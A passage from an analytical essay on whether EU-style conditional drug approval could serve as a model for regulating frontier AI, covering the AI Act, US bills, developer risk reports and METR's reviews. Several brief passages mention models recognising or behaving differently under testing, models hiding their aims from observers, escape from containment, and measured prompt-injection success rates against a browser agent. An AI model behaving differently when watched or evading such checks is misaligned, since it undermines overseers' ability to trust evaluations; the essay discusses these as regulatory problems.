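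McPhail and colleagues recommend that Canada adopt automatic expiry, stronger penalties, continuous publication of trial progress and a more active role for the regulator in designing trials. The EU already has expiry, and its experience suggests that expiry does less than one might hope. An approval lapses only if the company fails to apply for renewal, and a company with a profitable drug will always apply. Expiry still helps because the company has to present its case again and the regulator has to make a decision by a set date. Publication might add more. If every interim report were public, doctors and health services could see in the first year that a trial had recruited 24 patients instead of 60.

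Canada has since begun to strengthen its system. A 2018 change to its Food and Drugs Act made it an offence to breach the terms of an authorisation, but Health Canada needed further regulations before it could attach terms to any drug. A temporary order let it try the approach on COVID-19 vaccines and tests from September 2020.

### An economic case for more conditional approvals

All of these remedies are based on the view that early sales put the confirmatory trial at risk. *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals* (Xu, Lopomo and colleagues, 2025), an economic model from Duke University, presents early sales as a way to pay for the trial. Some drugs would never have a phase III trial if the company had to fund it before earning anything. Early sales bring in money sooner and raise later sales by making the drug familiar to doctors and patients.

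In the model, the company and the regulator agree on how well the drug is likely to work, but only the company knows what the trial will cost. The regulator has two ways to make the trial worthwhile. It can grant conditional approval for all or part of the market, or it can promise to accept a weaker final result than it otherwise would, which the paper calls leniency.

Let *a* be the share of the market that gets early access and *q* the chance of final approval. The company's expected income is

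*a* + (λ₀ + λ₁*a*) × *q*

where one unit is the profit from selling to the whole market during the trial. The term λ₀ is the later profit without any early sales, and λ₁ is the extra later profit that full early access brings. The company runs the trial if this income is at least as large as the cost.

For an invented example, let λ₀ be 2, λ₁ be 1 and the cost of the trial 1.8:

| Policy | Chance of final approval | Expected income | Does the company run the trial? |
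|---|---|---|---|
| No early access, normal final standard | 50% | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | No |
| Early access for everyone | 50% | 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 | Yes |
| Early access for 60% of the market | 50% | 0.6 + 2.6 × 0.5 = 1.9 | Yes |
| No early access, lenient final standard | 95% | 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 | Yes |

Early access for everyone pays the company more than it needs to run the trial. If the drug is unlikely to work, the regulator would do better to limit access so that fewer patients take a bad drug during the trial. Leniency also gets the trial done, but it means approving some drugs that the trial has shown to be poor value. Because the regulator does not know the trial's true cost, its best policy in the basic version of the model is a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. For a promising drug with a cheap trial, that offer is full early access and no leniency.

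Xu and colleagues fitted the model to data on real drugs. For one fairly unpromising type of drug, the expected value to society was $187 million with neither tool, $231 million with leniency alone and $270 million with conditional approval alone. Adding leniency to conditional approval made no visible difference. Multiplying the $83 million gain from conditional approval by 79 drugs gives more than $6 billion over a decade. That total is a high estimate, because it applies the figure for one type of drug to all 79, although the gain varies with how promising a drug is.

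The paper recommends that regulators conditionally approve some drugs with low expected efficacy and accept that they will have to withdraw more of them. The FDA withdrew 22% of the drugs it had conditionally approved between 2013 and 2017, which by the paper's rough calculation is about the right rate for drugs with an expected value of zero. EU law limits how far the EU could follow this advice, because it requires a positive benefit-risk balance. But a drug with negative value in the paper's model could still do patients more good than harm, because the model subtracts the drug's price from its value and the CHMP does not consider price.

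A bigger difficulty is that, in the model, the company always runs the agreed trial, the result arrives on schedule, and a failed drug leaves the market at once. Under those assumptions, early sales can only encourage research. In the example above, full early access earns the company 1 unit while the trial runs. If a failed drug then stays on sale for the same length of time again, and Translarna stayed longer, the company earns another unit from a product that does not work. It therefore has a reason to let the trial fall behind schedule. The $83 million is what conditional approval could be worth to a regulator that enforces its deadlines and removes failed drugs promptly.

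## How well drug approval fits frontier AI

As of the end of 2026, a company can release a frontier model in the EU or the US without permission from any authority. Conditional approval for AI would therefore first require a new power to keep a model off the market until its developer has produced evidence. The EU has long had this power over medicines.

### What developers must do before a release

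The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document how they built and tested a model, inform companies that build products on it, and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (partly by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, guard the model against theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

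The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concern when another part of the Act, on high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, takes effect. They do not add an approval step for models.

In the US, the binding duties come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. At the federal level, an executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to submit their most advanced models for a voluntary government security review before release. The White House had planned a 90-day review window but cut it to 30 days, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Another law firm, Pillsbury, notes that the order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement.

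The main bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, every developer of such a model would publish a report on the model's capabilities, risks and intended uses before or at release. Larger developers would also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development, would have to hire a licensed outside verifier and give it access to their unpublished records at any time.

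Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or release. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only on a new finding. The bill went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, no AI bill that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

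On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The FRONTIER Act sets similar thresholds, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, finds the draft weaker in other ways. Outside evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. But Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked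 AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the criticism.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

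### Which of these amount to approval?

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) stress in *An FDA for AI?* that approval regulation needs both compulsory testing and a regulator's decision before the company may go ahead. No frontier AI regulation now in force has both.

| Measure | Status | Required before release | Who can stop a model? | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Testing, documentation, notice to the Commission | The Commission, if it decides to act | Testing and disclosure |
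| US executive order | In force | Nothing; review is voluntary | Nobody | Voluntary disclosure |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, July 2026 | Published report | The Secretary of Commerce, by temporary order | Disclosure with an emergency brake |
| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | Outside evaluation | A federal court, at the government's request | Disclosure with a weaker brake |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Bill, September 2025 | Government testing | No release without testing | Compulsory testing, close to approval |
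| Amodei's proposals | Essay, November 2026 | Risk assessment, outside testing | The government, for risky training | Close to approval |

The fifth row covers the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Compulsory testing counts as approval only if an official can also refuse a release because of the results.

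Amodei's plan includes testing and a power to refuse, but it amounts to approval regulation only if developers have to wait for the government's permission. If training may go ahead unless the government objects, officials have to notice the danger and act in time.

This matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. If tests left it unclear whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, approval regulation would require the developer to resolve the doubt before release, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the developer could release the model and the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify any order against it. The bill does use a test much like the benefit-risk balance for medicines, since verifiers must judge whether a developer has reduced the risks enough for the model's benefits to outweigh them. But they do this as part of an ongoing review, during which the developer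 can sell the model.

### The case for a gate

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons for treating frontier models differently from other software. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model. Within a week, users had posted its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on several websites. A fine cannot undo such a leak, so the paper considers requiring a licence for wide release and possibly for development too. It would reserve licences for the riskiest activities, and it warns that they could be too burdensome for the models of 2023.

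*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out a full procedure, modelled mainly on how the US certifies new aircraft. A developer would need permission before a very large training run. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" setting out the conditions of release. Salvador argues that this suits AI because developers already work in similar stages, and because so few models need such large training runs that a regulator could examine each one closely.

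The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes the argument most relevant to the European record. Before the FDA existed, drug companies had little reason to find out how their products worked. Once they needed evidence to sell them, they paid for the research, and doctors and rival scientists also learned from it. The institute takes no position on whether the US needs an AI agency, but it thinks an approval requirement could make AI developers produce information that they now have good commercial reasons not to collect. It also wants developers to show that their products work, since nobody can weigh risks against benefits without evidence of the benefits.

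A hypothetical developer has a model with a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. A thorough test costs €5 million and would find any such flaw, which would cost €50 million to fix. If the flaw reaches the public, it costs the developer €60 million in fines and lost customers, and everyone else €900 million.

- Testing costs the developer 5 + 0.1 × 50 = €10 million on average.
- Skipping the test costs the developer 0.1 × 60 = €6 million on average, so it skips the test.
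- Counting everybody's losses, skipping the test costs 0.1 × 960 = €96 million on average.

If a model needs approval before release, the developer can't earn anything from it until it has done the test. A larger fine could have the same effect, because testing is cheaper once a released flaw costs the developer more than €100 million. But a fine works only if the authority discovers the flaw and can trace the harm to the model. The AI Now Institute says that rich technology companies often treat today's fines as an ordinary business expense.

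Carpenter and Ezell describe another incentive. A drug company usually has more products on the way, so it wants the regulator to trust it. AI developers release models more often than drug companies release drugs, so the incentive should be at least as strong for them.

The record on medicines supports the claim that regulators have the most leverage before a product reaches the market. Roughly half of the evidence promised under EU conditional approvals came late. Carpenter and Ezell cite a similar American finding: five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. These findings support requiring approval before release, but they also show a risk of conditional approval, which allows a product onto the market before all the evidence is in.

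### What would the authority approve?

A drug regulator approves a particular substance for a stated use. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that an AI model is nearly as well defined. Developers and customers can change its behaviour with further training, or connect it to software that gives it new abilities. After each change, someone has to decide whether the result is a new product. The decision also affects the evidence, because researchers can pool results from thousands of patients only if those patients all took much the same drug.

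Medicines have a milder version of this problem. When the coronavirus mutated, the EU approved adapted vaccines on less data than it had required for the originals, which was possible because the manufacturers applied for each change. Prescribing a medicine off-label, for a use that wasn't approved, is a closer parallel, because the product is the same but the trials may no longer be a good guide. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and most of what people do with it would count as off-label if it were a drug. For this reason, the AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style checks suit finished applications better than the models they are built on.

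The FRONTIER Act shows how a law might decide which changes to a model to regulate. It covers substantial modifications as well as the original training, and gives officials 180 days to define "substantial". Any such definition will include some trivial changes and miss some important ones, but it could work tolerably well for a developer's own updates. It is much less useful once the weights are public, because anyone can then alter the model without seeking approval.

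Medicines and AI models also differ in the risks they pose before release. A failed drug can sit on a shelf without harming anyone, but thieves can copy a trained model, and its developer can use it internally before releasing it to the public. That is why Anderljung and colleagues and Salvador both consider controls that begin before training. European drug law has no good equivalent, although regulators do authorise clinical trials in advance.

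### Harms that nobody can put odds on

Drug regulators know roughly which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, so researchers have standard ways to measure liver damage and estimate how often it occurs. Carpenter and Ezell argue that it may be impossible to estimate the probability of frontier AI's worst harms, and that some may be harms nobody has thought of. Testers who try to provoke bad behaviour from a model look mainly for failures they can imagine. Financial regulators had the same problem before the 2008 crisis, when their stress tests did not assume a severe enough fall in house prices.

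Medicines can also cause harms that nobody expected. No regulator could have put a probability on Vaxzevria's rare clotting disorder in 2020. Once doctors saw the disorder, they could count the cases. Each case harmed one person, so regulators had time to learn from the early cases and change their advice. A single AI-assisted attack could kill many people before regulators had any cases to learn from.

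Even a model that passes a large number of tests could fail often once it is widely used. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 clean tests, that is 3 in 10,000, or up to 30,000 failures a day if people use the model 100 million times a day. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. A model may also learn in training to behave well when it is being tested, whereas a drug acts the same way whether or not it is being studied.

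The most serious objection to the comparison with medicines is that AI has no established indicators of catastrophic risk, which Carpenter and Ezell call perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval regulation for AI. A regulator could try to get around this by testing for particular dangerous capabilities instead of estimating the chance of disaster. Those capabilities would then be surrogates, much as tumour shrinkage is for survival, and would have the same weakness, because nobody knows how closely a test score tracks actual harm.

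### Harm to people who never used the product

Most of a medicine's side effects fall on the patient, who also gets the benefit and can refuse the treatment. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model. The AI Now Institute makes a related point about everyday uses of AI. When an employer uses AI to screen applicants, the employer chooses the product, but its mistakes harm the applicants, who often don't know it is being used.

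Antibiotics are the nearest parallel in medicine. Each course gives resistant bacteria an advantage, and other patients may later catch infections that the drug no longer cures. Vaccines often protect people who did not receive them, but the weakened virus in the oral polio vaccine has occasionally spread from person to person and regained its ability to paralyse.

EU law lets regulators count risks to public health as well as to the patient, so a drug-style assessment of AI could in principle include harm to bystanders. Antibiotics are not a very encouraging example, though, because regulators approve them for their benefit to the patients who take them, and health services then try to limit resistance through prescribing rules. For AI, an authority would have to weigh the harm to bystanders before release, because no profession decides who may use a model and how often.

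The harm can also cross borders. If one country refuses to approve a model, someone elsewhere can still use it in an attack that harms that country's citizens. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that common international rules matter far more for AI than for medicines. They don't assume that countries would compete to have the weakest rules. Europe once regulated drugs less strictly than the United States did, and it later moved towards the American standard.

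### Many companies and users shape the outcome

A drug company controls what goes into a medicine, and licensed doctors and pharmacists control who gets it. With AI, one company may train a model, another may adapt it, and a third may build it into a product and decide which safeguards to switch on. The later companies often lack the expertise to test the model properly, and they may also lack the necessary information because the original developer keeps it confidential.

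Drug regulators do not fully control how people use a product either, since doctors can prescribe it off-label. But a doctor who does so has professional duties and may have to answer for the result in court, and an insurer can refuse to pay. The AI Now Institute calls such people and firms a "second line of defense" when the regulator has not been rigorous enough. AI has few equivalents so far.

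The objection is weaker for models that run only on the developer's own computers. The developer can see how customers use such a model, limit what they do with it and cut off those who abuse it. A drug company can do none of this once a pill has left the pharmacy. A model with public weights, however, is much harder to control in this respect than a medicine.

### Can a regulator see what developers are doing?

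Carpenter and Ezell name enforcement as the other main obstacle. Drug trials take place in hospitals, overseen by doctors, ethics committees and outside statisticians, so a company can hardly run one in secret. An AI developer can test a model in its own offices and leave no public trace. Close supervision can take a lot of work. In banking, for example, American government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

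Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre owners, and regulators who ask them, may be able to detect it. The expense also keeps the number of developers small. Both features help an approval scheme, but cheaper training methods could weaken them, and neither would reveal what a developer did privately with a finished model. Salvador lists unauthorised internal use among the main challenges for such a scheme.

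### What could still work

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation may not exist yet, but they don't think such regulation is impossible. They recommend learning from lighter rules first. Governments could require developers to register models and report incidents, and researchers could agree on standard tests. An authority with that experience could better judge which test results should stop a release.

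American drug law developed in a similar way. The 1906 act let the government remove bad medicines from sale but not stop them from being sold in the first place. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Congress did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962, by which time scientists had much better methods for running trials.

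The weakness of this approach is that it takes time, and Carpenter and Ezell accept that a catastrophe could happen before the lessons are learned. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI systems could be fully able to build their own successors in 2027, according to Hashim. If he is even roughly right, a regulator does not have the 56 years that separated the first American drug act from the requirement to prove effectiveness, and it would have to write its tests while already deciding which systems to approve.

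### Capacity, capture and large firms

Critics of approval also doubt that any authority could carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that one proposed federal framework relies on evaluation methods and audits that do not yet exist. The objection is stronger against approval, because a regulator without a valid test would have to refuse every application or guess.

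One decent reply is that the number of models is manageable. In 2025 the CHMP recommended 38 medicines with new active substances, and an AI authority would probably see fewer frontier models than that, unless every update counted as a new one. Another is that requiring approval creates demand for better tests, as it did in medicine. Still, Anderljung and colleagues are right to put standards and expert staff ahead of strict enforcement, because a regulator that does not understand the product will depend on the companies to explain it.

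That dependence is one route to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Another is funding, since fees from drug companies help pay for the FDA's reviews. The AI Now Institute complains that the agency has to account to those companies for its budget. Staff also move between the agency and the industry. Anderljung and colleagues suggest waiting periods before officials can take industry jobs, rotation of staff, and a role for independent experts and a wide range of interest groups.

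Private evaluators have a conflict of interest too. A lawyer quoted by Hashim expects the self-certified evaluators in Anthropic's draft to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators would need a licence, but developers would still choose and pay them. Drug companies also pay for their own trials, but a public committee judges the results. Having a public body judge the results of AI evaluations is probably the best protection against this conflict.

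The other worry is that approval would entrench the largest developers, which can most easily afford the paperwork. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The AI Now Institute, which wants stronger rules for AI, acknowledges that regulatory hurdles have reduced competition among drug companies. The EMA's record gives some reason for concern, since larger companies have had more success in getting their medicines into PRIME.

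Lawmakers can soften this effect by subsidising small developers' costs, as Anderljung and colleagues suggest, or by reserving the heaviest duties for the developers that spend the most, as the FRONTIER Act does. But a dangerous model is no safer because a small company developed it. The cost of training already keeps most companies from developing frontier models, so approval would add less to the barrier to entry than it would in a cheaper industry. The tension remains, because a regulator may come to prefer an industry with few developers, which is easier to regulate.

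### Does anyone propose conditional approval for AI?

None of these authors proposes the EU's conditional route for AI. Carpenter and Ezell, like the AI Now Institute, draw mainly on the FDA, Salvador on aircraft certification, and Anderljung and colleagues on licensing in several industries. The comparison therefore has to combine elements from different sources. For example, Salvador's deployment card could list a developer's duties, and the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit could supply the evidence for a renewal.

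Anderljung and colleagues come closest to proposing conditional approval for frontier AI. They sort models into four groups by assessed risk. One group is for models that showed no severe risk in tests but whose safety remains in considerable doubt. The developer could release such a model, but would limit who received the weights and watch closely for new techniques that made it more dangerous. After a set period, perhaps 12 months, the model could move to the lowest-risk group if no clear evidence of severe risk had appeared.

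Like conditional approval, the AI proposal allows release while important questions are still open and sets a time to revisit them. But it reverses the burden of proof. Converting a conditional approval to a standard one depends on good results from the required studies, whereas the AI proposal would require only a year without clear bad news, even if nobody had looked very hard for it. Under that rule, Translarna could have gained standard approval because no trial had proved that it did not work.

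## What a developer would have to show for a conditional approval

The EU's rules put the burden of proof on the company. To get conditional approval for a frontier model on the same terms, a developer would have to show that it met all four conditions in the European Commission's Regulation 507/2006: the model's benefits outweigh its risks, the developer is likely to be able to supply the missing evidence, the model would meet an unmet need, and the benefit of making it available immediately outweighs the risk of incomplete data.

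A hypothetical model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software could help hospitals and banks repair their systems, but it could also help criminals break into them.

### Does the model do more good than harm?

The CHMP weighs a medicine's benefits and risks for a stated disease and group of patients. An AI model may find security flaws, draft letters and answer medical questions, so the developer would first have to say which uses the assessment covers. An average over all of them would be misleading, because the convenience to millions of letter-writers could outweigh the harm from several attacks on hospitals. An authority could judge each main use separately, as the CHMP does when a company wants approval for two diseases.

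Most of the harm would still fall on people who never used the model. Suppose it brings its users €1 billion a year in benefits but could enable an attack that costs everyone else €100 billion. The expected harm equals the benefit if the chance of such an attack is 1% a year. At 0.1%, the expected net benefit is €900 million a year, and at 3%, the net loss is €2 billion. No existing test can distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 3% chance, a difficulty that Carpenter and Ezell stress.

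When data are missing, the CHMP expects a larger benefit. That approach works poorly for frontier AI, because doubling the benefit would only raise the break-even chance from 1% to 2%, and estimates differ by a factor of 30. A larger benefit also does nothing for outsiders, who never agreed to the risk.

A separate limit on the risk to outsiders, applied however much users benefit, would probably work better. The developer might have to show, for example, that the model with its safeguards gives an attacker little help beyond what existing tools provide. Researchers can test that more easily than they can estimate the chance of a disaster. But this would differ from the EU's condition, which weighs all benefits and risks together.

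The EU's usual requirement for complete manufacturing data would transfer well to frontier AI. A developer controls its own safeguards and security, much as a drug company controls its factory, so it could prove before release that they work. Only evidence that depends on wide use would come later. Anthropic's experience shows why such a rule is needed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's filters against help with biological weapons were off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. The filters could not have blocked anything in those exchanges, however well they performed in tests. Anthropic then revised the more favourable verdict it had reached in February.

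### Can a study supply the missing evidence?

Studies can answer many of the questions still open when a developer releases a model. Records from a few thousand customers could show how often the model damages the files it is working on. A randomised trial could measure whether hospital security teams repair more flaws with the model than without it. A duty to carry out such studies would closely resemble the specific obligations for a conditionally approved medicine.

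By contrast, a year of use without a catastrophe might teach us almost nothing about the chance of one. Suppose one expert puts that chance at 2% a year and another at 0.1%. A year without a catastrophe is 98% likely if the first expert is right and 99.9% likely if the second is. Someone who began the year thinking each expert was equally likely to be right would end it giving the first a 49.5% chance, down from 50%.

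A developer should fail this condition if no feasible study could answer its main open question. Approval under exceptional circumstances would be a poor substitute. Medicines usually qualify for it because few people have the disease, which also limits how many people the medicine can harm, and a popular AI model has no such limit. The developer would do better to make the question less important, for instance by removing a dangerous ability or restricting who can use it.

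Some questions fall between these extremes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists limitations of its analysis, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that abilities may change suddenly as models grow. Researchers may find ways to study both, but a developer could hardly promise a result by a set date. *Certified Safe* names two related obstacles to any approval scheme for AI: writing a complete list of requirements and designing a reliable experiment for each.

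Fast results matter more for AI models than for medicines. If a developer replaces its models every six months, the results of an 18-month trial will describe a model that few people still use. The required studies would have to be short, or examine something that later models share, such as a safeguard. The European Medicines Agency also encourages companies to plan how each possible result would affect their next steps. An AI developer could do the same before release by naming the results that would lead it to restrict the model.

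### Would commercial rivalry count as a need?

Under the standard for medicines, the developer of the flaw-finding model would have to show that hospitals cannot find dangerous flaws quickly enough with their current tools, and that its model helps considerably. A higher score than last year's model would not be enough. The developer could show both by having two groups of security teams check the same software, one with the model and one without it.

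Many new models would fail to show an unmet need, because an older model already does most of the same work tolerably well. They would then have to wait for complete evidence. This is harsh but consistent, since the need is part of what justifies accepting less evidence. A general-purpose model is a harder case, because it may meet an urgent need in one use but not in many others. An authority could approve it only for the use that meets the need.

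Developers also have reasons to release a model that have little to do with its users. Replying to a critic of Anthropic, Dario Amodei argues that the company can raise safety standards across the industry much more effectively if its models are at the frontier (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). The argument may be correct, but any developer could make it about itself, and to assess it an authority would have to judge the company's intentions and influence as well as its product. The EU's condition concerns patients, so a drug company cannot satisfy it by pointing out that a competitor is ahead.

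Rivalry between attackers and defenders is a better reason. If criminals already have a similar model, hospitals may urgently need one to protect themselves. Here the need is the users' own, and a developer can support it with evidence. But it only justifies giving the model to defenders, not releasing it generally.

Developers may also argue that a new model adds little danger because similar ones are already available. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August report considers both the total risk from its models and the extra risk they add given what others have released. He approves of covering both, and an authority would need both. Suppose five similar models together create a 5% yearly chance of a disaster, and an attacker who lost access to one would use another. Each developer could truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change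 almost nothing, while the total risk stayed at 5%.

### Available now, compared with what?

For a medicine, the last condition compares approval now with approval later. An AI developer has more choices, because it can release a model to fewer people or with fewer abilities. The invented figures below show why this matters for the flaw-finding model.

| First six months | Benefit (€ million) | Expected harm (€ million) | Balance (€ million) |
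|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release to vetted security teams | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Release to everyone | 500 | 400 | 100 |

Extending access from the security teams to everyone adds €300 million in benefits and €380 million in harm, so it does more harm than good, even though a general release looks worthwhile compared with no release. The developer should therefore have to show that a wide release is better than the best narrow one. The CHMP sometimes makes a similar comparison when it approves a drug for a smaller group than the company wanted.

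The zeros in the first row are too simple, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and its developer can use it internally. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how most Anthropic employees have had access to a model that the company never released. An authority that counted only public releases would overestimate how safe it is to wait. Anthropic's August report covers unreleased models and describes a review before internal use, but nobody outside the company approves that use.

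### Limiting the approved use

A medicine's approval names a disease and a group of patients. An AI authority could similarly limit who uses a model, which tools it can operate, how much it does without a person's consent, and who gets its weights. The "deployment card" proposed in *Certified Safe* could list these limits. As in the EMA's adaptive pathways pilot, the developer would start with a narrow approval and apply to widen it as evidence arrived.

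| Limit | Possible first approval of the flaw-finding model | Evidence that could support widening it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Vetted security teams | Few attempts at misuse, and proof that safeguards stopped them |
| Tools | Reads software but cannot run it | Very few harmful actions in an isolated test system |
| Autonomy | A person confirms every important step | Records showing that people seldom had to correct it |
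| Weights | Stay on the developer's computers | Tests of the model without its safeguards |

Developers already release some products in stages. In August 2025 Anthropic gave 1,000 paying subscribers a version of Claude that operates a web browser. The main danger was that instructions hidden in a web page could take control of it. In Anthropic's tests, such attacks worked 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. The company blocked the tool from financial sites and had it ask permission before buying or publishing anything. By November, Anthropic reported that attacks worked about 1% of the time against a newer model on a different test, and it opened the tool to everyone on its most expensive individual plan. Other paying customers got access in December.

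Anthropic limited its Mythos model more strictly. In April 2026 it gave a preview only to selected companies and organisations, which used it to find and repair security flaws. Amodei counts the delay in public release among the safety measures that cost Anthropic most commercially. Mowshowitz agrees that these measures were costly, but thinks other considerations forced the company to take several of them.

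OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, went further before it published the weights of two models in August 2025. Users can train the safeguards out of such models, so OpenAI first trained a version of the larger one to be as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. This is the right kind of test for a release of weights because it examines what users could turn the model into. But a conditional approval should probably exclude public weights, since nobody can recall them if later evidence is bad.

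In all three cases the developer chose the limits and decided when its own evidence was good enough to relax them. Under an approval scheme it would have to convince a regulator. Some unapproved people would still get access, as they do with medicines, because approved users can share accounts or lose passwords, though a developer that hosts the model itself can catch some of this.

### What developers publish today

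Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran and the results. Some also publish risk reports covering several models. The most structured of these come close to a safety case, which is an argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough.

Anthropic's August report has a chapter on misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developers did not intend. One of its main claims is that severe, widespread misalignment that the company has not noticed is "very unlikely". It gives four separate arguments for this, each of which alone concludes only that it is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to reach the stronger conclusion is reasonable if they would not all fail for the same reason. If two arguments each have a 20% chance of missing a problem, and the chances are independent, both miss it 4% of the time.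 But if a model that hides its aims whenever people watch it would defeat both, the figure could be as high as 20%. An assessor would therefore need to know how far the arguments depend on each other.

A developer that writes its own risk report also chooses which risks to cover. Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic's report does not include cyberattacks among its core threats. Under a drug-style scheme, the authority would decide which risks the report must cover, and the developer of the flaw-finding model could not leave out cyberattacks, the model's most obvious danger.

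Outside reviewers have found further weaknesses. Anthropic claimed in its February 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, concluded that the evidence did not support this claim (METR, 2026). Part of the evidence came from a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. That evidence would come too late for an approval, since the applicant has to prove its case before the product goes on sale.

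The August report raised a different problem, because the public version gave little idea of how close AI was to doubling the speed of Anthropic's research. It stated that AI was making the research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This was accurate as a central estimate. METR also read a private version. Brinsa reports that the central estimate there was just under two, and that Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

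METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) accepts that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

On the same day METR published a larger investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of its team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate of 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. METR's staff had interviewed researchers and seen training data, forecasts and scores for unreleased models. But according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, saying the details could help other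 developers move faster.

The table compares this investigation with the EMA's work and with a lighter METR review of the misalignment chapter from October. The last column comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

| | EMA | METR's investigation, November 2026 | METR's lighter review, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
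| What the assessors see | The full application, including unfavourable trials | Extensive internal data, but Anthropic could decline requests; no use of the unreleased models | Anthropic's internal risk report only |
| Who controls publication | The EMA, after hearing the company | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and did | Anthropic could redact or veto the review, and did neither |
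| If the evidence is too weak | The CHMP can recommend refusal | METR can publish its opinion | METR can publish its opinion, unless Anthropic vetoes it |

The EMA does not repeat a company's trials, so it also relies on data that the applicant collected. But the company has to answer the agency's questions if it wants approval. The agency publishes the CHMP's opinions on renewal, as well as its own assessment report without the commercially confidential details, so doctors who disagree with a decision can see most of the reasoning behind it. Readers of METR's investigation, by contrast, have to rely on METR's judgement for the most important points.

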